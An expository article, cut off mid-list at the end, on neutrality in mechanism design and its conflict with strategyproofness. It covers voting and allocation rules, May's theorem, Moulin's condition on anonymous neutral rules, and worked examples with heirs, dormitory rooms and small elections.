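# Neutrality in mechanism design and its conflict with strategyproofness

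## What it means for a mechanism to ignore labels

In mechanism design, a rule is neutral if its outcome does not depend on the names of the candidates or items. If everyone renames the items in the same way, the outcome is renamed in that way too and otherwise stays the same. This seemingly mild requirement often leaves designers with very few rules, and sometimes none, when it is combined with strategyproofness (the guarantee that nobody gains by lying) and one further condition, such as that no single person decides everything.

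Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to reach good decisions when the relevant information is private. A town choosing a mayor, or a family dividing an estate, has to ask people what they want, and people may choose their answers to get a result they prefer. A *mechanism*, or rule, is a fixed procedure that turns the reported preferences into an outcome. Economists call the people who report "agents".

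### Reports, outcomes and lies

In an election, each voter submits a ranking of the candidates, and the list of these rankings, one per voter, is the *profile*. In an example from Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), voters 1 and 2 rank candidate a above candidate b, and voter 3 ranks b above a. The plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places, elects a.

A mechanism is *strategyproof*, or truthful, if no agent can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Plurality is strategyproof with two candidates and an odd number of voters, since a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. It is not strategyproof with three candidates. Suppose voters 1 and 2 report a, b, c (best to worst), voters 3 and 4 report b, a, c, and voter 5 reports c, b, a. Candidates a and b tie with two first places each. If voter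 1's ballot breaks ties, a wins, which is the worst result for voter 5. If voter 5 had put b first, b would have won by three to two.

Suppose two heirs divide a bicycle, a car and a piano by round robin, taking turns to pick one item, with no money changing hands. Heir 1 picks first and likes the car best, then the piano, then the bicycle. Heir 2 likes the piano best, then the bicycle, then the car. If both are honest, heir 1 gets the car and the bicycle, and heir 2 gets the piano. But because heir 2 likes the car least, heir 1 can leave it until last. If heir 1 pretends to like the piano best, heir 1 gets the piano, heir 2 takes the bicycle, and heir 1 then gets the car. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, explain that round robin is generally not truthful because there is no point in taking a desirable good early if nobody else wants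 it.

A rule is not strategyproof if any agent can gain by lying at even one profile. Under a strategyproof rule, agents don't need to guess what the others will report.

### Renaming the items

Write P for a profile, f for a mechanism and f(P) for the outcome the mechanism returns. Let π be a renaming of the items, that is, a reshuffling of their names in which each item takes exactly one name and no two items share one. Then πP is the profile after the same renaming in every agent's report, and πf(P) is the original outcome after that renaming. A mechanism is *neutral* if, for every profile P and every renaming π,

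f(πP) = πf(P).

A rule is neutral if renaming the items in all the reports and then running the rule gives the same result as running the rule first and then renaming the items in its outcome. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, state the condition this way for rules that merge many rankings into one, and Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences*, do so for rules that allocate goods. Neutral rules are also called "permutation-equivariant" or "item-symmetric".

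The two heirs can serve as a check. Let π turn "car" into "piano", "piano" into "bicycle" and "bicycle" into "car". Round robin then gives:

| | Heir 1 reports | Heir 2 reports | Heir 1 gets | Heir 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile P | car, piano, bicycle | piano, bicycle, car | car and bicycle | piano |
| Renamed profile πP | piano, bicycle, car | bicycle, car, piano | piano and car | bicycle |

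Applying π to the outcome in the first row turns "car and bicycle" into "piano and car", and "piano" into "bicycle". That is the outcome in the second row, so the equation holds here.

Satisfying the equation for one renaming does not show that a rule is neutral, because the equation has to hold for every renaming. For example, one rule gives heir 2 whichever of the piano and the bicycle heir 2 ranks higher, and gives heir 1 the rest. At both profiles in the table, this rule produces the same division as round robin. A different renaming swaps the car and the piano and leaves the bicycle alone, so heir 2's original report becomes car, bicycle, piano. Heir 2 originally received the piano, so a neutral rule would now give heir 2 the car. This rule gives heir 2 the bicycle, because it excludes the car by name from what heir 2 can receive.

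The rule that withholds the car is truthful but not neutral. Heir 2 gets whichever of two items they prefer by reporting honestly, and heir 1's report has no effect. Round robin is neutral but not truthful, so neither property implies the other.

Two simpler rules show that a strategyproof rule may or may not be neutral. In a *dictatorship*, one fixed agent's favourite wins. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, the dictator cannot gain by lying, because the rule always picks the dictator's top reported alternative, and nobody else can gain because nobody else's report matters. A dictatorship is also neutral, because if everyone renames the candidates, the dictator's favourite still wins under its new name. The second rule elects candidate a whatever the ballots contain. Nobody can gain by lying because the rule ignores the ballots, but it is not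 neutral. If we swap a and b on every ballot, a neutral rule would have to elect b, whereas this one still elects a.

Neutrality alone never rules out truthful reporting. Designers may want neutrality to be fair to candidates or to keep an arbitrary numbering of goods from affecting who gets what. Their goal conflicts with strategyproofness only when they add a third condition that excludes dictatorship.

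### Names of agents and names of whole outcomes

Neutrality is easy to confuse with *anonymity*, which concerns the names of the agents. A rule is anonymous if swapping agents' names changes the outcome only by swapping those names in it. Two voters who exchange ballots leave the winner unchanged, and two agents who exchange reports in an allocation problem also exchange what they receive. Athanasoglou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university department ranking job applicants. An anonymous rule gives all faculty members an equal say, whatever their seniority or field, while a neutral rule prevents the applicants' identities, and with them their demographic and social characteristics, from biasing the result.

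Dictatorship is neutral but not anonymous, while an election rule that always picks the same candidate is anonymous but not neutral. Osborne and Rubinstein mention a less extreme rule that ranks a above b only if at least two thirds of the voters prefer a, which counts all voters equally but favours b. Even with honest voters, no rule that must name a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral in an election with two voters and two candidates, because the voters may rank the candidates in opposite ways.

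Renaming items can also be confused with renaming whole outcomes. The two are the same in an election, where the outcome is a candidate, but they differ when the outcome is an allocation of items. If three people each get one of three houses, there are six possible allocations. The names of the houses can be reshuffled in six ways, but the names of the allocations can be reshuffled in 720 ways. Requiring a rule to respect every reshuffling of allocations is therefore much stronger than requiring it to respect every reshuffling of houses.

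*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) includes a definition of this stronger kind, which covers every permutation of the full set of outcomes. That suits settings where agents may value outcomes in any way, but not the allocation of houses. The natural assumption there, which *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) states, is that each agent cares only about the house they receive, and so is indifferent between any two allocations that give them the same house. If we swapped the names of just two allocations, one giving agent 1 house a and the other giving agent 1 house b, agent 1 would strictly prefer one allocation with house a to another that also gives them house a. No agent in the model has such preferences, which is why definitions of neutrality for allocation problems rename the items.

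### Which preferences survive a renaming

The same difficulty can arise with the items or candidates. The left side of the equation, f(πP), has a value only if πP is a profile that could occur. So neutrality makes full sense only if the set of admissible preferences, the *domain*, contains every preference obtained by renaming the items in an admissible one. Babaioff and Manaker Morag include this condition in their definition of neutrality and call such a domain "permutations-closed".

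Many familiar domains qualify. The set of all rankings of the candidates does so trivially. The set of additive preferences, in which an agent gives each good a value and judges a bundle by the sum, also qualifies. So does the set of lexicographic preferences, in which an agent compares two bundles by the best good that is in only one of them. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an heir who prefers any share with the house to any share without it, and only then considers whether the share includes the car. Renaming the goods gives another lexicographic preference with the goods in a different order.

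Candidates on a left-right line do not fully qualify. Preferences are *single-peaked* on a line if each voter has a favourite position and prefers candidate b to candidate a whenever b lies between a and that favourite. This is the definition used in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), and it allows a voter to rank candidates on opposite sides of the favourite in either order. With three candidates, Left, Middle and Right, it means that nobody puts Middle last, which leaves four of the six possible rankings. The share falls quickly as candidates are added. Of the m! rankings of m candidates, only 2^(m−1) are single-peaked on a given line, as Feld and Grofman note in *Partial single peakedness*. That is 8 out of 24 for four candidates and about one in a hundred for seven.

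If we swap the names Left and Middle, a voter who reported Right, Middle, Left now reports Right, Left, Middle, which is one of the two excluded rankings. The rule is not defined for that profile, so f(πP) in the equation f(πP) = πf(P) has no value. Apart from the renaming that changes nothing, only the mirror image, which reverses the whole line, keeps every single-peaked ranking single-peaked. A designer can still ask for symmetry between left and right, but that is a much weaker property than neutrality, and the names on a political line carry information about who is next to whom.

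Neutrality needs a similar adjustment when items come in several categories. If each student in a seminar must receive one topic and one date, renaming a topic as a date makes no sense. *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* (2015) uses "category-wise" neutrality, under which items are renamed only within their own category.

### The properties that join them

A rule is *deterministic* if it returns exactly one outcome for each profile, with no ties and no chance. Voting theorists call such a rule *resolute*. Plurality as Grossi defines it is not resolute, because it returns all candidates tied for the highest count.

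Preferences are *strict* if they contain no ties between different options. In an election, this means no ties between candidates. Where agents receive several goods, it means no ties between bundles, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, an agent who values three goods at 3, 2 and 1 has no ties between single goods but values the first as much as the other two together. Strictness matters here because an agent with ties may have no single favourite, and breaking the tie alphabetically makes the outcome depend on the options' names.

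An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, and a rule is Pareto efficient if it always returns such an outcome. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example of a truthful and neutral rule that is not Pareto efficient. Agent 1 picks one of three goods and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values the goods at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 takes the first good and gets a value of 11, while agent 2 gets a value of 2. If they traded bundles, agent 1 would get 20 and agent 2 would get 10.

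A rule is *non-bossy* if an agent cannot change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) gives an example of a bossy rule. Agent 1 always picks first. If agent 1 ranks a certain object x second, agent 2 picks next, and otherwise agent 3 does. Suppose agent 1 takes a, and agents 2 and 3 both want x most. By moving x into or out of second place, agent 1 decides which of them gets it, while still receiving a. The rule is truthful because agent 1 gets their favourite either way and no other agent can affect their own place in the queue.

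That example refers to x by name, so it is not neutral, but bossy rules can be neutral too. Babaioff and Manaker Morag describe one in which the first agent takes their favourite goods and the rest go to the others according to the *first* agent's preferences. Non-bossiness is probably the hardest of these properties to defend on its own merits. Of the three properties it studies, strategyproofness, non-bossiness and category-wise neutrality, *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* calls non-bossiness the least natural. But non-bossiness makes proofs much easier, which partly explains why it appears so often.

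In a *serial dictatorship*, agents choose one after another from what is left, in an order fixed before anyone reports. The bossy rule above is not a serial dictatorship, because its order depends on agent 1's ranking. When each agent takes one item, a serial dictatorship has every property on this list. It is truthful because no report can change when you choose, and you do best by taking your favourite remaining item. It is neutral because its instructions never mention an item by name. It is non-bossy because you can affect later agents only by taking a different item. With strict preferences it is also Pareto efficient, because an agent can do better only by receiving something that an earlier agent took.

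### Why the two properties can collide

Pareto efficiency constrains a rule one profile at a time, so a designer can pick any efficient outcome at each profile without considering the others. Neutrality and strategyproofness both compare what the rule does at different profiles. Neutrality links a profile to those obtained by applying the same relabeling of alternatives to every report, and strategyproofness links it to those in which one agent's report has changed. A choice at one profile therefore restricts the choices at many others, and the two conditions together may be incompatible with the designer's other requirements.

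With two voters and three candidates, each voter has six possible strict rankings, so there are 36 profiles. The designer of a deterministic neutral rule chooses only the winners at the six profiles where voter 1 reports the ranking a, b, c. Every other ranking by voter 1 is a renaming of this one, so these six winners determine the other thirty.

Suppose the rule is also truthful, and that it elects a when voter 1 reports a, b, c and voter 2 reports b, a, c. Voter 2 prefers b and would switch to any ballot that made b win, so truthfulness requires that no such ballot exist. Hence b never wins when voter 1 reports a, b, c. By neutrality, the same holds under every renaming of the alternatives, so voter 1's second choice never wins at any of the 36 profiles.

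If the rule instead elects b at that first profile, the same argument with the voters exchanged shows that voter 2's second choice never wins. The rule cannot elect c, which both voters rank last. If it did, truthfulness for voter 2 would mean that c wins whenever voter 1 reports a, b, c, and so, by neutrality, that voter 1's last choice always wins. Truthfulness for voter 1 would likewise mean that voter 2's last choice always wins. Both conclusions cannot hold when the two voters have different last choices.

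Under every deterministic, neutral and truthful rule for two voters and three candidates, one voter's second choice never wins. When voter 1 reports the ranking a, b, c and voter 2 reports c, b, a, candidate b is the obvious compromise, but no such rule can elect it because it is second on both ballots.

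## Why designers want neutrality, and when labels should count

A designer who wants a truthful rule that can elect the compromise candidate might drop neutrality. How much this would matter depends on how neutrality benefits the people involved. The usual reasons for neutrality come from elections and apply only partly to dividing goods.

### Candidates and the people who back them

Candidates and their supporters have a stake in an election. Xia (2022) reports in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that voting theorists widely regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands" of fairness.

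Neutrality protects voters as well as candidates. Suppose nine club members choose between a and b, and a needs six votes to win. If five members vote for a and four for b, b wins. The rule is anonymous, yet each supporter of b has more influence than each supporter of a. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) cites a 1951 complaint that special majorities give minority views extra weight in this way. It also cites the political theorist Charles Beitz, for whom anonymity and neutrality together express the idea that a fair method treats each person's preference equally.

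### The person who draws up the list

Neutrality also limits the power of whoever numbers the candidates or goods. Many voting rules can produce ties, and a common remedy is to elect the tied candidate ranked highest on a list fixed beforehand. Whoever writes that list decides every tied election. Similarly, whoever wrote the rule that withholds the car from heir 2 chose the car, rather than the piano, as the good heir 2 can never have.

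This protection has limits, because even under a neutral rule the organiser may decide who can stand, or whether a dinner service counts as one good or as forty, and either choice can change the outcome. Xia also describes breaking ties by the ranking of one fixed voter, which is neutral but only transfers the organiser's power over ties to that voter.

### May's theorem

The classic argument from symmetry is a theorem about two options, x and y. Each voter supports x, supports y or is indifferent, and the group's result is x, y or a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives for each condition a rule that breaks it and keeps the other three:

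| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every set of votes gives exactly one result (a tie counts as a result) | Majority rule, except that equal votes adopt both options |
| Anonymity | Exchanging voters' ballots changes nothing | Majority rule, except that voter 1's vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | Reversing every vote reverses the result | x needs more than twice as many votes as y to win |
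| Positive responsiveness | If the result is x or a tie and one voter moves towards x, the result is x | An option wins only if everyone votes for it; otherwise there is a tie |

The proof first shows that equal votes must produce a tie. Suppose x and y have the same number of supporters and x wins. If every voter reverses their vote, y wins by neutrality. But each option still has as many supporters as before, so x wins by anonymity. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out a win for y. From a tie, positive responsiveness makes x win as soon as one voter moves towards x, and further moves towards x keep it the winner. So x wins whenever it has more votes, and by neutrality the same holds for y.

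In May's theorem, strategyproofness can replace positive responsiveness when the number of voters is odd, nobody is indifferent and the rule must choose either x or y. An anonymous rule can use only the number of votes for x. Under a strategyproof rule, an extra vote for x can never make x lose, because a supporter of x would then vote for y instead. So x wins exactly when it gets at least some quota q of the n votes, and y wins when it gets at least n − q + 1. Neutrality makes the two quotas equal, so q = (n + 1)/2, a simple majority.

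With two options, then, majority rule is the only rule that is truthful and neutral and treats voters equally. Every quota rule is truthful and treats voters equally, so neutrality is the condition that excludes supermajority rules.

The theorem does not extend to more than two candidates. May thought that comparing options in pairs would be enough, but Kenneth Arrow replied, as Hansen recounts, that with three or more options many rules meet all the conditions, including plurality and adding up rank points. Majority comparisons can also form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, recovered part of the result for large electorates. They proved that if some anonymous, neutral rule that respects unanimous preferences avoids such cycles on a set of preferences, majority rule avoids them there too.

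### Fairness standards that mention no names

In the division of goods, the argument for neutrality often starts from the standards people use to judge the result. Two common ones are EF1, under which any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied bundle, and the maximin share, the most an agent could secure by dividing the goods into bundles and receiving the worst one. Babaioff and Manaker Morag point out that neither standard depends on what the goods are called. A rule that depends on the names therefore needs some other justification.

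A rule can meet a fairness standard that ignores the names of the goods without being neutral. For example, two heirs might divide a car and a piano under a rule that always gives heir 1 the car. The division always satisfies envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) because each heir gets one good, but the rule is not neutral. Conversely, always giving heir 1 both goods is neutral but unfair, since heir 2 gets nothing. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) makes the same point about the fairness notions it studies, which neither imply neutrality nor follow from it.

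Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, define a *share* as the value that an agent can demand from any division. It is a function s(v, n) of the agent's valuation v and the number of agents n, and renaming the goods in v must not change its value. They compare a share to a contract in which the agent reports a valuation and the allocator promises a bundle worth at least the share. One example is the value of the agent's n-th best good. If one of two heirs values the car at 6, the piano at 5 and the bicycle at 1, that heir can demand 5, and could demand the same if the three numbers belonged to other goods.

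The contract restricts the allocator much less than neutrality would. The car alone and the piano alone both satisfy it, and the allocator may choose between them by name. The contract also gives an agent who judges it by the worst bundle it permits no reason to lie. Whichever two goods the heir reports as best, at least one is truly worth 5 or less, and the allocator may hand over just that one. Babaioff and Feige prove that for any share the allocator can always honour, there is another, at least as large, that the allocator can also always honour and that gives such an agent no reason to lie. An agent may still gain by lying once the allocator has settled on a particular procedure, so this property is not strategyproofness. For example, round robin always honours the n-th-best-good share but is not truthful.

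### A protected status quo

Laws often favour one option on purpose. Goodin and List mention the two-thirds majorities that the US Congress needs to override a president's veto, and the majorities of three-fifths or more that nearly a third of American states required for tax increases. In a footnote to the later version of their paper, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008), Dasgupta and Maskin call neutrality "hard to quarrel with" in political elections but allow that a nation may want to change its constitution only with overwhelming support.

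The Law & Liberty blog post *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a breach of neutrality shows only that someone must justify the privilege. It justifies supermajorities for spending laws on the grounds that special interests favour such laws disproportionately. Goodin and List also ask for a justification of the size of the bias, which is harder to give because arguments for some protection of the status quo rarely explain why the quota should be three-fifths rather than two-thirds. They add that there may be no single status quo to protect. Member states of the European Union, for example, start from different laws, so treating any one of those laws as the default would be arbitrary.

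A special majority rule can also be neutral if every option needs the same quota and nothing wins when none reaches it, but many votes then end without a decision. Goodin and List prove that a rule can have at most two of three properties: a veto for minorities, neutrality, and no ties when one option has more votes than the other. Simple majority lacks the veto, the usual special majority lacks neutrality, and the version with equal quotas allows ties even when one option has more votes.

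Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*, measures how much neutrality a quota preserves. In the club of nine, b wins when a has five votes to b's four, and b still wins if everyone switches sides. If a has six votes to b's three, a wins, and b wins if everyone switches. The labels matter only when neither side has six supporters. A rule is *q-neutral* if reversing all preferences changes the winner exactly when some option has at least q strict supporters. Hermida-Rivera proves that, for each quota q above half the voters, the qualified majority rules with that quota are the only rules that are anonymous, q-neutral and responsive, meaning that extra support never makes the winner lose.

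The argument for q-neutrality is that a lopsided vote shows legislators are fairly sure which option is better, while a close vote shows they are in doubt and should therefore avoid a risky and costly reform. That seems reasonable when the reform is the riskier option, but the theorem does not determine which option is riskier. For each quota, two rules meet the conditions, one protecting each option, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

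### Tenants, school places and market prices

Sönmez and Unver (2010), in *House allocation with existing tenants*, study colleges where some students already occupy dormitory rooms. Suppose Ana lives in room 1, Ben lives in room 2, and neither may end up in a room they like less than their own. If both prefer room 1, Ana must keep it. Now swap the room names in both reports, so that both prefer room 2. A neutral rule would give room 2 to Ana and leave Ben with a room he likes less than his own. Sönmez and Unver therefore use a weaker condition, under which only the names of vacant rooms are interchangeable. They identify the only rules that meet this condition, are truthful and Pareto efficient, protect tenants, and satisfy a consistency requirement.

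Priorities at schools cause the same conflict, but only when they differ between schools. *Justified Fairness in House Allocation Problems* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) mentions both exam scores and proximity as grounds for priority. If every school ranks applicants by the same exam, students can choose in order of their scores, and this rule, a serial dictatorship, is neutral. If each school favours children who live nearby, Ana may have first claim on one school and Ben on another, and a neutral rule cannot respect both claims.

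Goods can also differ in public value. *Fair Division with Market Values* (Barman, Ebadian and colleagues, 2024) notes that divorce settlements and estate divisions often aim at nearly equal market value, and that the law sometimes requires it. Suppose two heirs divide a painting and a ring, each worth 100 on the market, and two chairs worth 1 each. Giving one heir both the painting and the ring would violate EF1 at market prices. However a rule divides all four goods, one heir gets at least two of them, and if the rule is neutral, some renaming of the goods gives that heir the painting and the ring. So no rule that is neutral towards the heirs' reports can always meet the market standard. The paper shows that some division always satisfies EF1 both by the heirs' own values and at market prices, so neutrality is the only obstacle here.

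In all these cases the name stands for a fact, such as who lives in a room or what a ring would sell for. The designer can add that fact to the input and rename it along with the reports. If the renaming also applies to the record of tenancies, Ana now lives in room 2 and should keep it. A rule that protects tenants can be neutral in this wider sense, but this condition is much weaker. For a fixed record of tenancies, it restricts the rule only under renamings that leave the record unchanged, and with two occupied rooms the only such renaming keeps every name the same.

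### Whom neutrality protects

Coreno and Feng call neutrality an "object-side" requirement and contrast it with requirements on how a rule treats agents. One of these is *fair treatment of equals*, which requires that a fixed priority order decide which of two agents does better whenever they report the same ranking. They show that a neutral rule can violate it. For instance, let three agents choose houses in the order 1, 2, 3 if agents 1 and 2 report the same ranking, and in the order 3, 2, 1 otherwise. This rule ignores the houses' names, but when agents 1 and 3 report the same ranking, agent 1 does better if agent 2 also reports it, and agent 3 does better if not.

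Unlike candidates, houses cannot be treated unfairly, so neutrality in allocation is open to the objection that it protects things without interests at the expense of people. Suppose a college gives one newcomer, Ana, first claim on room 1 and another, Ben, first claim on room 2. If they want different rooms, each gets their favourite, and if they want the same room, the one with first claim gets it. Over the four possible preference profiles, each gets their favourite three times. A neutral rule that also gives both their favourites when they want different rooms must favour the same person in both conflicts, because the conflicts differ only in the rooms' names. If that person is Ana, she gets her favourite four times and Ben twice. Both rules are strategyproof, but the non-neutral rule shares the advantage more evenly.

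The example depends on the rooms being about equally popular. If everyone wants room 1, first claim on room 2 is worth nothing, and the college has favoured Ana before anyone reports a preference. So the objection is strongest when the designer knows enough about the items to balance the claims, and then the items' names already carry information. How much a designer gives up by requiring neutrality also depends on the setting, but *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* remarks that neutrality greatly reduces the available mechanisms.

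### Equal numbers of wins

Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, propose a condition weaker than neutrality for single-winner elections. A rule is *consequentially neutral* if every candidate wins at the same number of profiles. Every deterministic neutral rule meets this condition, as do many others. With two voters and two candidates, x and y, there are four profiles and sixteen possible rules. Four of these rules are neutral and six are consequentially neutral. (The formula in their working paper gives twelve, because it counts each assignment of profiles to candidates twice.) The two additional rules elect one candidate whenever the voters agree and the other whenever they disagree. One of them elects x even when both voters prefer y, so consequential neutrality does not guarantee that a rule treats voters or candidates sensibly.

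Adding Pareto efficiency excludes such rules, but in this small case it excludes too much, because it leaves no anonymous rule under which the two candidates win equally often. If both voters prefer the same candidate, that candidate must win. The other two profiles differ only in which voter prefers x and which prefers y, so an anonymous rule must choose the same winner at both. That candidate therefore wins at three of the four profiles, and the other wins at one.

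Ozkes and Sanver prove that an anonymous, deterministic and consequentially neutral rule exists whenever there are more candidates than voters. If the number of candidates is prime and does not divide the number of voters, the rule can also be Pareto efficient. Their construction for two voters and three candidates elects any candidate whom both voters rank first. Otherwise it chooses between the two first choices using a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each candidate wins in 12 of the 36 profiles.

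Equal counts give equal chances only if all profiles are equally likely. If most voters rank a or b first, b loses nearly every tie. The weaker condition also doesn't make this rule truthful. Suppose voter 1 ranks b first, c second and a last, and voter 2 ranks a first. If voter 1 reports honestly, the rule elects a, voter 1's last choice, but putting c first elects c, voter 1's second choice.

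## Symmetric inputs on which a neutral rule cannot choose

Neutrality can make a deterministic rule impossible even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose some renaming π leaves a profile P unchanged, so that πP = P. The neutrality equation f(πP) = πf(P) then gives f(P) = πf(P), so π must also leave the outcome unchanged. If π changes every outcome the rule could return, no deterministic neutral rule can choose an outcome for P.

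### Two goods of equal value

A rule must give one of two heirs a car and the other a piano, and each heir values both goods at 10. Swapping the names "car" and "piano" changes neither heir's report but turns each possible division into the other. A deterministic rule must choose one division, so it cannot be neutral.

The argument depends on each heir getting one good. A division that gives heir 1 both goods is unchanged by the swap, but it violates EF1, because heir 2 would still envy heir 1 after one good was removed from heir 1's bundle. So when agents may value goods equally, no deterministic neutral rule always satisfies EF1, whether or not it is truthful.

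This failure is harmless for the heirs, because neither cares which good they get. More generally, if renaming the goods leaves every report unchanged, each agent values the outcome and its renamed version equally. A designer can therefore weaken neutrality slightly, requiring only that renaming the goods never change how much anyone values what they receive.

The problem also disappears if one heir prefers one of the two goods. If heir 2 prefers the piano, swapping the goods' names changes heir 2's report, and a neutral rule can use that report to decide who gets what.

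### One free choice for each group of profiles

With strict preferences and named agents, no profile is symmetric. Any nontrivial renaming of the candidates puts a different name in some position of each agent's ranking, so it changes every report. With m candidates, the m! renamings of a profile therefore produce m! different profiles.

Ozkes and Sanver use this to count the neutral rules. With n voters there are (m!)^n profiles, which fall into (m!)^(n−1) groups of m! profiles each. Two profiles are in the same group if one is a renaming of the other. The designer may pick any winner at one profile in each group, and neutrality then determines the winner at the rest of the group. These choices never conflict, because exactly one renaming turns the chosen profile into each other profile in its group.

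With two voters and three candidates, the 36 profiles form six groups, so 3^6 = 729 of the 3^36 (about 150 million billion) deterministic rules are neutral. That share shrinks towards zero as voters or candidates are added, but some neutral rules always exist.

### Voters without names

The problem returns if the rule must also be anonymous. An anonymous rule can use only the *tally*, the number of voters who submitted each ranking. A renaming that leaves the tally unchanged can therefore prevent the rule from choosing, even if it changes every ballot.

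In the simplest case, voter 1 ranks x above y and voter 2 ranks y above x. Swapping the candidates' names leaves the tally unchanged, so a neutral rule based on the tally cannot choose either candidate, as in the proof of May's theorem. Unlike the heirs, these voters care about the result, because choosing either candidate would make one of them lose.

The same situation arises when three voters rank three candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns each ballot into one of the other two, so the collection of ballots stays the same even though every candidate has a new name.

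A rule can still elect a candidate from a symmetric tally if that candidate's name stays the same under every renaming that preserves the tally. Xia calls such a winner a "fixed-point decision". Some anonymous, neutral and deterministic rule can choose a winner from a profile if and only if the profile has such a candidate.

### Moulin's condition

The economist Hervé Moulin showed that an anonymous, neutral and deterministic rule is impossible exactly when the number of candidates m is a sum of divisors of the number of voters n, each greater than 1. The sum may repeat a divisor or have only one term.

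One half of the proof constructs a bad profile. Suppose there are six voters and five candidates. Since 5 = 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6, split the candidates into a block {a, b} and a block {c, d, e}. Let a renaming move every candidate one step around its own block, so that a becomes b, b becomes a, c becomes d, d becomes e and e becomes c. Applying it repeatedly to the ranking a, b, c, d, e gives six different rankings before the first one returns:

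- a, b, c, d, e
- b, a, d, e, c
- a, b, e, c, d
- b, a, c, d, e
- a, b, d, e, c
- b, a, e, c, d

If each voter submits a different one of these rankings, the renaming preserves the tally but moves every candidate, so no candidate can win. In general, applying the renaming repeatedly produces as many distinct rankings as the least common multiple of the block sizes. That number divides n, so equally many voters can submit each ranking.

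The other half shows that a neutral rule can choose a winner from every tally unless m is such a sum. Let g be the number of renamings that preserve a given tally. These renamings turn any ballot into g different rankings, and voters must have submitted each of these equally often, or the tally would change. The ballots therefore split into batches of g, so g divides n. Two candidates belong to the same block if one of the g renamings turns one into the other. Equally many of the renamings take a given candidate to each member of its block, so the size of each block divides g, and hence n. If no candidate has a block to itself, the block sizes are divisors of n greater than 1 that add up to m. If m is not such a sum, every tally therefore has a candidate that all the renamings preserving it leave unchanged, and the designer can elect that candidate.

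Moulin also proved a stricter condition: if the rule must also be Pareto efficient, it exists only if no number from 2 to m divides n. If n is even, half the voters can rank a first and b second while the other half rank b first and a second, with everyone agreeing on the order of the rest. Efficiency rules out everyone except a and b, and swapping those two leaves the tally unchanged, so the rule cannot choose between them. For a larger divisor d, the same problem arises when d equal groups of voters rank the same d candidates at the top in rotating order.

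Conversely, Ozkes and Sanver give a rule that works whenever the condition holds. It keeps the candidates with the most first places, deletes all others from the ballots, and repeats until all remaining candidates have equally many first places. The number of remaining candidates then divides n, so if no number from 2 to m divides n, only one candidate remains.

| Voters | Numbers of candidates (2 or more) for which an anonymous, neutral, deterministic rule exists | The same, if the rule must also be Pareto efficient |
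|---|---|---|
| 2 | All odd numbers | None |
| 3 | All numbers except multiples of 3 | 2 |
| 5 | All numbers except multiples of 5 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | None | None |
| 15 | 2, 4 and 7 | 2 |

With an even number of voters, no anonymous, neutral and efficient rule can always choose a single winner. Ozkes and Sanver also show that every such rule must sometimes produce a tie of d candidates for each divisor d > 1 of the number of voters, up to the number of candidates, and that the rule of repeated deletion produces ties of no other size. With six voters and five candidates, two-way and three-way ties are unavoidable, but four-way and five-way ties are not.

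These conditions assume that every voter ranks all the candidates. Allowing shorter ballots rules out a suitable rule in more cases. In New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, close to a million voters could each rank up to five of 13 candidates, and Xia shows that no anonymous, neutral and deterministic rule exists for that election, whatever the exact turnout. This is because voters may name just one candidate. Suppose each of seven candidates gets x such ballots and each of the other six gets y. Rotating the names within each group leaves the tally unchanged but moves every candidate. Every whole number from 30 upwards can be written as 7x + 6y, so such a profile exists for any turnout of at least 30. It is very unlikely to occur, but a rule has to be defined for every profile.

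### When symmetry picks the winner

With two voters and three candidates, anonymous, neutral and deterministic rules exist, since 3 is not a sum of 2s, but every such rule sometimes elects a candidate whom both voters rank last. Suppose voter 1 reports a, b, c and voter 2 reports b, a, c. Swapping the names a and b leaves the tally of rankings unchanged, so neither a nor b can win, and the rule must elect c.

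This also happens with other numbers of candidates. Ozkes and Sanver cite a theorem of Campbell and Kelly that if the number of candidates exceeds the smallest prime divisor of the number of voters, there is a profile at which any anonymous, neutral and deterministic rule must elect someone whom every voter ranks in the bottom half.

Symmetry can also force a sensible choice. If voter 1 reports a, b, c and voter 2 reports c, b, a, swapping a and c leaves the tally unchanged, so the rule must elect the compromise candidate b. In the remaining symmetric case with two different ballots, the voters agree on their favourite but not on the order of the other two, and the favourite must win. That leaves the designer two choices, one when the ballots are identical and one when they are rotations of each other, such as a, b, c and b, c, a. With three options for each, nine of the 729 neutral rules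 are also anonymous.

None of the nine rules is truthful, because each must elect b when one report is a, b, c and the other is c, b, a, and no truthful, neutral and deterministic rule can do that.

### Three truthful ways to settle a tied vote

With two options and an even number of voters, a designer who wants a truthful rule has three simple ways to deal with a tie:

- **A default option.** Option x wins unless y has more votes.
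- **A casting vote.** If the vote is tied, the option that the chair voted for wins.
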